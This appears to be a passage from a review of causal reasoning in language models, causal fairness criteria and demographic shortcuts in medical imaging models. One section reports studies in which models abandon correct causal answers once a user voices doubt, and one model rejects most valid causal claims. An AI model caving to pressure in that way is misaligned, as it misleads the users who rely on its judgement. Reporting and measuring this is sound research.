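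The deletions don't prove this. Some of the questions are about ordinary probabilities and don't need a causal graph. A model could also calculate the answer when it has the numbers and guess from general knowledge when it doesn't. Such guesses would often be right, because the effects in many of CLadder's stories run in the direction people would expect.

Results on a second benchmark, CounterBench, are also hard to interpret. Commercial models scored between 49% and 52% on its counterfactual questions, close to chance. Clarke and colleagues describe the prompt as "one-word", which presumably means it asked for an immediate yes or no. The random forest, trained only on CLadder's surface features, scored 79% on CounterBench, so this benchmark too contains patterns that a model could exploit without reasoning.

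### Analysing data and choosing experiments

More realistic tests give a model data and tools. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates artificial datasets with matching stories and asks language-model agents to analyse them by writing code. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The soil's permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The agent must either identify the variables it would be wrong to adjust for, or answer that adjustment can't work or that the data can't determine the effect.

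GPT-6 Astra was correct on 96% of tasks with a single right answer, which in some cases was to abstain. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were each correct on 81%, and Kimi K3 on 67%. Each run had only about 34 such tasks, so small differences mean little. Still, GPT-6 Astra could usually recognise when a dataset didn't support a causal conclusion.

Agents do much worse when they have to work out what to test. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates failing production systems, such as a greenhouse with falling output. An agent can run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a fix. The simulation assigns the controls' causal roles at random, so an agent can't rely on facts it recalls from text. In some systems, a control's correlation with output has the opposite sign from its effect.

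An agent passed if its fix achieved at least 90% of the best available improvement and its explanation of the cause was mostly correct. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. The table shows how far four of the models got in their first run.

| Model | Tested a relevant control on its own | Tried a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
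|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

GPT-6 Astra nearly always tested a relevant control, but often missed the right dose or a second control that it had to change. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. Some failures had more to do with memory than with causal reasoning. Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. Showing GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its pass rate from 41% to 56%.

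By contrast, nine of 17 models, with at least one agent design, answered at least 96% of simple causal questions correctly when the question specified which comparison to make. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on a harder set of such questions, but it repaired almost none of the failing systems.

A short script ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them. It fixed 51% of the systems, almost as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which fixed 53%. Correlations can thus be a useful guide to what to test, as long as recommendations are based on experiments. However, the script couldn't explain the causes well, and it failed when there were two causes.

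*CausalGame* (2026) found similar weaknesses in 30 models that played survival games with hidden confounders, biased samples and measurement errors. All the frontier models stayed well below the best achievable survival rate of about 82%. More reasoning didn't consistently help, and even successful agents struggled to identify the hidden mechanism.

Open-ended questions remain difficult for models too. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked models to trace the consequences of counterfactual scenarios over long periods. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but every model was far from perfect.

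### Pressure to change a correct answer

A model may reach the right causal conclusion and then abandon it when a user objects. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested this with short cases in which a model had to judge whether an argument for an intervention was valid. After the model answered, correctly or not, the user said they suspected it was wrong and asked it to rethink.

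| Model | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% |

When the user expressed general doubt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned three-quarters of its correct answers. GPT-3.5 improved because it corrected all its mistakes and kept most of its correct answers. In a separate test, the user argued for the flawed conclusion, and most models hardly changed their answers. General doubt therefore misled the models more than a specific wrong argument did. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, changed little overall, so the large drops in accuracy may not occur in current models.

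A model can also be too cautious about causal claims. When Chang asked whether associations were causal, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96% of the invalid claims but also 60% of the valid ones. A test with only spurious correlations would have made it look almost perfect.

Chang's remedy is a second model that checks whether the first model's answer follows from its reasoning, and sends the answer back if it doesn't. This can catch a model that identifies a confounder and then agrees with the user anyway, but it won't catch wrong reasoning if the answer follows from it.

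*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) checks a language model's reasoning against the rules of causal graphs, such as the back-door criterion. Its method, CALVER, samples several answers from the model and selects the one that best satisfies the rules. The usual approach is to select the most frequent answer, which can go wrong when a question has several correct answers. Suppose a model has to name a valid set of variables to adjust for. If four of its ten answers repeat the same mistake and the other six are split equally between three valid sets, each valid set appears only twice, so voting selects the mistake.

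On questions of this kind, CALVER selected a correct answer 42.1% of the time, compared with about 30% for voting, a reward model or another language model acting as judge. The method requires a causal graph, which a person can supply or a model can build from text. If the graph omits a confounder, CALVER can approve an adjustment that leaves the estimate biased.

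## Fairness criteria defined on causal paths

Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to a university with two departments. Engineering admits 60% of its applicants and history admits 20%. Neither department treats men and women differently, but 80% of the men apply to engineering and 80% of the women apply to history. The university therefore admits far more men:

men: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

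women: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

Someone who knows only these two rates can't tell how the gap arose. The table compares the original policy with three others, keeping the applicants and the total number of places the same.

| Policy | Engineering admits (men / women) | History admits (men / women) | University admits (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% / 60% | 20% / 20% | 52% / 28% |
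| Biased | 52% / 28% | 52% / 28% | 52% / 28% |
| Balanced | 40% / 40% | 40% / 40% | 40% / 40% |
| Compensating | 45% / 60% | 20% / 35% | 40% / 40% |

The biased policy produces the same overall rates as the original but puts women at a disadvantage in both departments. The balanced policy moves places from engineering to history until both departments admit 40% of applicants. The compensating policy leaves history harder to enter but gives women a 15-point advantage in each department.

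The original policy resembles a real case from the 1970s. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) report that Berkeley's graduate programmes accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant, and it disappeared within departments.

Figures for each department would distinguish the original policy from the biased one only under a causal assumption. Suppose schools discourage girls from engineering, so that only the best-qualified women apply. If engineering then admitted men and women at the same rate, it would hold women to a higher standard. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) argue in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that statistical measures alone can't separate the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data. The rest of this example assumes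 that sex affects department choice and that no hidden factor affects both department choice and admission.

### Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness

Demographic parity requires a predictor or decision rule to give every group the same rate of favourable results. If A is the protected attribute and Ŷ is the prediction or decision, the condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The balanced and compensating policies satisfy this criterion. Checking it requires no causal graph, but it can't distinguish a university that ignores sex from one that offsets one difference with another.

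Another simple rule, fairness through unawareness, forbids the use of the protected attribute. It can make a fair predictor unfair, as Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) show in *Counterfactual Fairness* with an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple version,

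preference for red = aggressiveness + group membership

An insurer that looks only at the car will overcharge the group. If it also knows each driver's race, it can subtract the effect of group membership, recover how aggressively each person drives, and charge only for that.

Kusner and colleagues propose that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Formally, a predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and protected attribute a, and for every alternative value a′,

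P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

U stands for the person's background factors, which an analyst infers from x and a, as in the calculation of Joe's exam score. The condition is counterfactual invariance applied to a protected attribute.

The original admissions policy fails this test. A woman who applied to history had a 20% chance of admission, but as a man she would probably have applied to engineering and had a 60% chance. The balanced policy passes because everyone has a 40% chance whichever department they choose. The compensating policy has equal overall rates but fails because a woman applying to history has a 35% chance, whereas a man has a 45% chance in engineering or a 20% chance in history.

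The simplest way to build a counterfactually fair predictor is to use only inputs that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Kusner and colleagues tried this with data on 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, where the task was to predict first-year grades. They believed that race and sex affected both entrance exam scores and earlier grades, which left no usable input. So they predicted the exam scores and earlier grades from race and sex, and kept only the residuals, the amounts by which a student did better or worse than predicted. A second version inferred each student's hidden "knowledge" from the exam scores and earlier grades.

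| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Residuals | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors had errors 5% to 6% larger than the predictor that used all the features. But these errors measure how far the predictions are from actual first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues believe are biased. Whether the predictors are fair depends on the researchers' causal model, which the data can't confirm.

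### Allowing some paths and forbidding others

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of the protected attribute, including those that many people would accept. Path-specific fairness forbids only some of them. Let Π be the set of forbidden paths from the protected attribute to the decision D, and let D_{Π,a′} be the decision if the attribute changed to a′ along those paths alone. The condition is

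E[D_{Π,a′} | X] = E[D | X]

Some versions compare broader groups of people than those with exactly the same features X. If Π contains every path, the condition is the same as counterfactual fairness.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, by Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), illustrates the idea with a college that admits students on the basis of a test. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their test scores both by improving academic preparation and by giving access to coaching for the test. An admissions committee might accept the effect of preparation but not of coaching. To test for the effect of coaching, an analyst recalculates an applicant's score with the opportunities the applicant would have had as a member of another race, but with their actual preparation. The admissions rule is fair by this criterion if the applicant's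 chance of admission stays the same.

In the university example, the important question is whether to allow the path from sex through department choice to admission.

| Criterion | Original | Biased | Balanced | Compensating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Path-specific fairness, department choice allowed | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

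Whether the original policy is fair depends entirely on that choice. One could argue that applicants are responsible for where they apply, and that a university can't admit people to engineering if they didn't apply to study it. One could also argue that schools and families steer women away from engineering, or that the university should have given more places to a subject that so many women want to study. The same causal graph fits both arguments because it shows which effects exist, while deciding which of them are acceptable is a moral and legal judgement.

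US law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, whereas disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is a business necessity, such as a test of a skill the job requires. Plečko and Bareinboim link disparate treatment to the direct path from the attribute to the decision, and disparate impact to any other path that necessity doesn't justify. The match is imperfect because, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out, a practice can be unlawful under federal employment law even if sex was only one of several motives for it.

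### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Plečko and Bareinboim also divide a disparity into parts. Their standard fairness model sorts variables into the protected attribute A, the outcome Y, mediators M that A may affect, and confounders Z that correlate with A but that A doesn't affect. For a change from group a₀ to group a₁, the effects without confounders are:

observed gap = P(y | a₁) − P(y | a₀)

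direct effect = Σ_m [P(y | a₁, m) − P(y | a₀, m)] P(m | a₀)

indirect effect = Σ_m P(y | a₀, m) [P(m | a₁) − P(m | a₀)]

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the decision-maker treats the group differently but the mediators stay as they are in group a₀. The indirect effect is the change when only the mediators differ. If there are confounders Z, an analyst calculates both effects for each value of Z and averages them over the population. The spurious effect is the observed gap minus the total effect of A. For example, if a court's risk model gives younger defendants higher scores and defendants of one race are younger on average, age contributes to the spurious effect of race.

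For the change from men to women, the original policy has a direct effect of zero and this indirect effect:

60% × (0.2 − 0.8) + 20% × (0.8 − 0.2) = −24 points

The biased policy has a direct effect of −24 points and no indirect effect. The balanced policy has neither effect. Under the compensating policy, a direct effect of +15 points cancels an indirect effect of −15 points. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a predictor to satisfy demographic parity is almost never enough to bring the separate causal measures to zero as well.

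Direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total. Suppose engineering admits 60% of men but only 40% of women, and history still admits 20% of each. The university now admits 52% of men and 24% of women, a gap of 28 points. The direct effect is −16 points and the indirect effect is −24, which add up to −40. The sum is too large because the direct effect is calculated as if 80% of women applied to engineering, where the bias is, when only 20% do. Calculating the effect of department choice with women's admission rates instead of men's gives −12 points, and the parts then add up to −28. Anyone who says that department choice explains a certain share of the gap therefore has to specify whose admission rates they used.

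The choice of graph can matter even more. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) describe a tool called FairMind in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*. It calculates these effects from a dataset and has a language model write a report on them. They applied the method twice to US census data on whether people earned more than $50,000 a year:

| Confounders | Mediators | Observed gap | Main finding |
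|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Working hours | 19 points | Direct effect of about 16 points |
| Family relationship, native country | Working hours, occupation | 17 points | 97% of the gap is spurious |

The first analysis suggests that most of the gap is a direct effect of sex. In the second, the total effect of sex is only 0.5 points, so Berarducci and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial discrimination.

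Both conclusions depend on questionable assumptions. In the first graph, sex has no effect on education. In the second, it has no effect on a person's family relationship, although the possible values of that variable in the original version of these data include "husband" and "wife". Most married people therefore can't be compared with people of the other sex who have the same value, and treating the variable as a confounder removes its whole contribution from the effect of sex. Software can automate the calculation and the report, but a person still has to justify the assumptions in the graph.

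### Comparing the effects of decisions across groups

Other causal criteria leave the protected attribute alone and ask what would happen to people under different decisions. Let Y(1) be whether an applicant would graduate if admitted, and Y(0) whether they would graduate if rejected, perhaps from another university. Nilforoshan and colleagues discuss three criteria of this kind:

- Counterfactual predictive parity: among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted.
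- Counterfactual equalised odds: among applicants who would graduate if admitted, each group has the same admission rate, and the same is true among those who wouldn't graduate.
- Conditional principal fairness: groups have the same admission rate among applicants who have the same Y(0) and Y(1) and share certain other characteristics.

Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply to each department would graduate if admitted, and the departments can't tell which ones. Under the original policy, half of the rejected applicants of each sex would have graduated, so the university satisfies counterfactual predictive parity. But it admits 52% of the men who would graduate and only 28% of the women who would, so it violates counterfactual equalised odds.

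If Y(0) is also unrelated to sex, department and admission, the policy satisfies conditional principal fairness when the "other characteristics" include department, because each department admits men and women at the same rate, and violates it otherwise. Choosing which applicants to compare therefore requires the same judgement about department choice.

These criteria avoid the question of what it would mean to change someone's race or sex. They still require estimating how rejected applicants would have done if admitted, and admission records don't contain those outcomes.

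### Whether anyone can intervene on race or sex

Modularity is the assumption that intervening on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that it fails for sex and race, because many of their supposed effects are part of what they are as social categories.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with religion. Belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not effects of a separate trait of being Catholic. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the category would have changed, and we couldn't assume that being Catholic would still affect an employer's decisions in the same way. Similarly, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. Calculating how a university would treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men do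 therefore requires assuming a society in which sex means something else.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's second argument is that a graph that separates sex from the wider pattern of how women are treated leaves out what makes the direct effect discriminatory. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind. Rejecting women is wrong in a further way, because it is part of a pattern that includes steering them towards some careers and away from others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest drawing diagrams of what constitutes a social category before debating which ways of acting on it are unfair.

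Kusner and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for a combination of more specific changes. Each change might be possible on its own, even if making them all together is not. For example, experimenters can change the name on a job application.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés with randomly assigned names that were stereotypically Black or white, and the names affected how many callbacks the résumés received. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) argues that this experiment is a sound test for racial discrimination even though nobody's race changed. The experiment changed a signal, the name, which mattered because employers treated it as information about race. What counts as such a signal depends on social facts and moral judgements, so the analysis is compatible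 with the view that race is a social construct.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) examines a related proposal, which replaces race with the decision-maker's perception of race. Weinberger objects that perception can't replace race throughout a causal graph. An employer's perception of an applicant today can't explain why the applicant had fewer opportunities to gain qualifications years ago.

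The replies work best for direct effects. The university could randomise the sex shown on application forms and see whether admission rates changed. No similar experiment could change the upbringing that led applicants to choose a department, yet counterfactual fairness depends on what they would have chosen with a different upbringing. For that criterion, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection remains serious.

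### Counterfactuals that the data can't determine

Even someone who accepts the idea of changing a person's sex may be unable to calculate the result. Of every 100 women in the example, 80 apply to history. If all 100 had been men, 80 would have applied to engineering. At most 20 of those 80 could be women who already apply to engineering, so at least 60 must be history applicants. This means that between 75% and 100% of the women who applied to history would have applied to engineering as men. As men, these history applicants would have had an average chance of admission between 50% and 60%, compared with their actual 20%.

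Neither observational data nor a randomised experiment could narrow this range, just as neither could settle whether a patient who died would have lived without treatment. The original policy fails counterfactual fairness at every value in the range, but a university that wanted to give each woman the chance she would have had as a man would need the exact figure.

Kusner and colleagues recommend treating structural equations as provisional. When several models are plausible, a developer can require a predictor to be approximately fair under all of them. Average direct and indirect effects require weaker assumptions. Analysts can calculate these effects from observational data under the standard fairness model, provided there are no hidden common causes.

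### Whether counterfactual fairness is only demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal machinery adds little. They offer a proof in each direction:

1. Suppose a predictor uses only background factors that are independent of the protected attribute. Its predictions then have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity.
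2. Take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, and define a person's background factor as that predictor's output. A new predictor that copies this factor is counterfactually fair, because the factor stays the same when the protected attribute changes.

In their experiments, two simple algorithms designed for demographic parity did better than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on measures of fairness, accuracy and speed.

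Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original proposal, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the first step holds in simple cases but not in general. For example, racial groups may differ in average age. Race doesn't affect a person's age, so a predictor that uses age can be counterfactually fair while giving the groups different average scores.

He objects mainly to the second step. Calling a predictor's output a background factor doesn't show that the output would have stayed the same if the person had belonged to another group. Suppose a university scores each applicant by how far their test result is above or below the average for their own sex, in standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve for each sex, the scores have the same distribution for men and women, so the university satisfies demographic parity.

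If a woman scores +1, her score as a man would depend on the correlation between the results that the same people would get as women and as men, and the data can't show what this correlation is. If it is 1, she would still score +1 and the system is counterfactually fair. If it is 0.5, she would score only +0.5 on average.

Silva's counterexample shows that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are not equivalent for a given causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter recognise that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness when the model is fixed, and their result assumes the developer can choose the model. But a developer who chooses a causal model after building the predictor can describe any system with equal group rates as counterfactually fair, and observational data alone can't prove the developer wrong. An auditor therefore needs independent reasons for accepting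 the model.

### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

Causal fairness can also conflict with the aims of the people who want it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 80 places at a college that wants to admit more women. Half of each group are strong applicants with an 80% chance of graduating, and the rest have a 40% chance. A lottery would admit about 40 men and 40 women, and 48 of them would graduate. If the college instead admitted 38 strong men and 42 strong women, 64 would graduate. Anyone who wants more graduates and doesn't object to having more women would prefer this policy to the lottery.

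Economists say that the second policy strongly Pareto dominates the lottery, meaning that every stakeholder prefers it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies satisfying counterfactual equalised odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness are almost always dominated in this way. Since counterfactual fairness is a special case of path-specific fairness, the result covers it too. The main assumptions are:

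- The number of places is limited.
- Stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about how much extra value to place on diversity.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so large numbers of applicants don't tie.
- For path-specific fairness, an applicant's value in one group doesn't exactly determine what it would have been in another.

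As in the causal hierarchy theorem, "almost always" means that the exceptions have probability zero.

The proof for counterfactual equalised odds shows where the conflict comes from. Under these assumptions, an efficient policy admits the best applicants in each group down to some cut-off. If admission rates must be equal among applicants who would graduate, one group's cut-off determines the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. With both cut-offs fixed, admission rates among applicants who wouldn't graduate can be equal only by coincidence. The same argument applies to ordinary equalised odds, which involves no counterfactuals, so the problem isn't specific to causal criteria.

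Counterfactual predictive parity is less restrictive and can allow an efficient policy. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it also leads to dominated policies in some common cases, including certain distributions in which the group the college wants to help has a lower average chance of graduating.

Path-specific fairness can require a college to admit applicants by lottery. Suppose an applicant with any test score might have had any other score as a member of a different race. The applicant's chance of admission must then equal the average chance across those possible scores. If the highest chance anyone has is 90%, the average for that person can equal 90% only if every chance in it is 90%. Applying the same reasoning to everyone else shows that all applicants must have the same chance. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race didn't affect age, it could choose by age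 but still not by test score.

This result depends on how race affects scores. If a change of race would alter every applicant's score by the same amount, say 5 points, the college could satisfy the criterion without a lottery by using cut-offs 5 points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. But the law-school predictor that used residuals depended on the strong assumption that effects are uniform, so the lottery result would not apply to it.

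The theorem about dominated policies doesn't cover a rule that forbids only the direct use of race. Changing race along the direct path alone doesn't change the test score, so an applicant's value in one group determines their value in the other, which violates the theorem's last assumption. Someone who thinks department choice is an acceptable path can therefore require the university to ignore sex, and the theorem won't apply.

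One can also object to the theorem on moral grounds, because it compares policies only by whom they admit and how many graduate. Someone who believes that applicants have a right to be treated as they would have been had they belonged to another group may accept fewer graduates and less diversity to honor that right. But a college that adopts a causal criterion because it expects more diversity should check whether the resulting policy increases it.

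### Fair predictions in an unfair world

Silva responds to such problems by separating predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness, as he now explains it, limits the information that goes into a prediction about one person. A college can then combine these predictions with other aims, such as a minimum number of students from a certain background. He acknowledges that the original paper used "prediction" and "decision" loosely. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the criterion to decisions, where it conflicts most clearly with other aims.

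Silva illustrates counterfactually fair prediction with the example of a disability that makes studying harder. Suppose the disability lowers the test score of anyone who has it by 10 points, and two applicants, one with the disability and one without, both score 70. The first would have scored 80 without the disability, and the second would have scored 60 with it. A predictor that averages each person's two possible scores gives the first applicant 75 and the second 65. The first applicant's prediction is higher because they earned the same score in harder circumstances.

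The same adjustment can hide a real risk. If the disability also makes university harder, the first applicant may still be less likely to graduate. Similarly, a business owner who faces prejudice from customers may be more likely to default on a loan even if the bank's prediction is fair, so approving the loan could leave the owner in debt. Silva suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and a counterfactually fair one to rank the rest. He also argues that the owner shouldn't have to bear the whole cost of failure, and that governments or charities could cover part of it.

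## Shortcuts that carry race, sex or other protected attributes

Causal fairness criteria treat race or sex as a variable in a graph. A chest X-ray or an anonymous résumé doesn't state either, but a model can often infer them from the input and use them as shortcuts. Removing this information makes a model's errors more equal across groups in some experiments but makes little difference in others, because unequal errors can have other causes.

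### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays, including some from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, the networks had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists generally assume that they can't see a patient's race in an X-ray. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three experienced radiologists to predict race from 480 X-rays, and they did barely better than guessing.

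Gichoya and colleagues could not determine what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diagnoses did little better. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing information about bone density, which can differ between racial groups, left the AUC for identifying Black patients at about 0.95. In most cases, one ninth of the image was almost as informative as the whole, so a developer can't remove the signal by covering one part of the image.

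Other types of scan may contain less information about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from ultrasound videos of the heart. The race predictions also worked poorly at other institutions, and the study attributes them to known confounders.

### Unequal errors at new hospitals

A network that can identify a patient's race may not use race for diagnosis. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between identifying race and using it. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and measured how often the models classified ill patients as healthy, which is called underdiagnosis. This rate differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

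The researchers then measured how well a simple classifier could predict age, race or sex from each model's internal features. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in underdiagnosis, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82. The models also differed in their training settings, so these correlations don't prove that the encoded information caused the gaps.

Correcting the models provides stronger evidence. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients. Group DRO and adversarial training closed this gap with little loss of AUC. But models with more equal errors across groups often had less equal calibration.

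The improvement did not reliably carry over to X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another test, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly classified ill men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men.

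Developers usually can't measure these fairness gaps in advance at every hospital that might use their model. Across 42 tests, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training, which removes this information, also did best on average. This is the best evidence in medical imaging that removing demographic shortcuts can make a model fairer at new hospitals.

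### Three causes of unequal error

Three common causes of unequal error call for different remedies:

- **A demographic shortcut.** The model uses race or sex because it correlates with the diagnosis in the training data. Rebalancing the data or removing the information can help, as rebalancing did in the chest X-ray experiment by Müller and Berens.
- **Under-representation.** The training data contain too few people from a group for the model to learn how a disease looks in them. The model is then worse at distinguishing ill from healthy people in that group, and the remedy is to collect more data about them.
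- **Real differences.** A disease may be more common in one group or look different there. The remedy may be a different decision threshold or better measurements, and removing demographic information can do harm.

An invented example shows how removing information can do harm. Suppose an X-ray can show a clear sign of a disease, a faint sign or none. Among ill patients, 50% have a clear sign and 30% a faint one. Among healthy patients, 5% have a clear sign and 15% a faint one. These percentages are the same in groups A and B, which are equal in size, but the disease affects 40% of group A and only 10% of group B.

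A patient with a faint sign then has a 57% risk of disease in group A but an 18% risk in group B. With a clear sign, the risk is 87% in group A and 53% in group B. If a model can't tell the groups apart, the best it can do is predict 40% for a faint sign and 77% for a clear one. The table shows what happens if a hospital flags every patient whose predicted risk is above a threshold.

| Model and threshold | Ill patients missed (A / B) | Healthy patients flagged (A / B) |
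|---|---|---|
| Can infer the group, 50% | 20% / 50% | 20% / 5% |
| Can't infer the group, 50% | 50% / 50% | 5% / 5% |
| Can infer the group, 50% for A and 15% for B | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |

Removing group information makes the error rates equal, but only because the model now misses more ill people in group A. Nobody in group B is better off. The model's predictions are also less well calibrated, since 77% is too low for group A and too high for group B. With separate thresholds, the hospital can find more of the ill patients in group B, but it also raises more false alarms.

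Whether the first model in the table relies on a shortcut depends on where the hospital is. Using group membership would make the predictions worse at a hospital where the disease was equally common in both groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that sex is a causal factor in breast cancer, so a model should rely on it to the extent that it affects risk. Race may affect disease only indirectly, for example through income, and the size of that effect can vary between places and over time.

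### What happens when researchers remove the information

Experiments suggest that racial gaps in X-ray models often don't come from a simple racial shortcut. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features of large pretrained networks. These classifiers distinguished Black from white patients with an average AUC of 0.83. But removing the information a linear model could use to predict race from the features lowered the AUC for diagnosis by only 0.0015. The features encoded heart failure less strongly than race, but removing heart failure lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.018, because heart failure is closely related to many of the diagnoses.

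The AUC for diagnosis differed by 0.071 on average between the racial groups where the models did best and worst, and by 0.070 after the researchers removed race. When they also removed heart failure and an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, the difference rose to 0.079. They attribute the gap mainly to real differences between the groups, since the share of patients with a given finding differed by up to 20 percentage points. Some of the gap may be noise, because the best and worst of several small groups will differ even if a model is equally good for all of them. After the removal, a neural network could still identify race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more complex diagnostic model might use the remaining information about race.

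Askari and Golnari had more success with age in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026). They removed linear information about age, race and sex from the features of two pretrained networks, then trained small neural networks to make diagnoses. The table shows how much more often the resulting models classified ill patients as healthy in one group than in a comparison group.

| Groups | First network: before → after | Second network: before → after |
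|---|---|---|
| Under 40, compared with the largest age group | 16.7 → 5.4 points | 13.6 → 10.1 points |
| Black patients, compared with white patients | 9.5 → 4.4 points | 10.6 → 9.6 points |

The changes for younger patients were statistically significant, but the larger change for Black patients was not. The removal reduced the AUC for diagnosis by 0.01 to 0.02. With the first network, it also turned a small advantage for patients aged 80 and over into a small disadvantage.

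Kim and colleagues compared how well models ranked patients in each group, while Askari and Golnari counted errors at a fixed threshold. Removing linear information about a group makes its average features the same as everyone else's. This can bring the groups' scores closer together and make their error rates more equal, even if the model ranks patients within each group no better.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found that using the same threshold for all racial groups accounts for much of the racial difference in errors. They trained 117 chest X-ray classifiers and tested them at two US hospitals that recorded race. Within each hospital, no classifier had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC. But false-positive rates differed significantly for 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median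 difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

A low false-positive rate often came with more missed disease. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the classifiers typically wrongly flagged a given finding in 13% of the X-rays without it for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients. They detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. As in the invented example, the same threshold produced different error rates in the two groups.

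When the researchers combined data from the two hospitals, 40 of the 117 classifiers showed a significant racial difference in AUC. The hospitals had different proportions of each racial group, so differences between hospitals could look like differences between races. An audit should therefore compare groups within each hospital.

Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, but this did not reduce the differences in false positives between groups. Under-representation could still be a cause, because they trained the final classifiers on unbalanced data. They also had too few patients in some groups to detect small differences in AUC. They suggest that developers check the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test whether separate thresholds would solve the problem.

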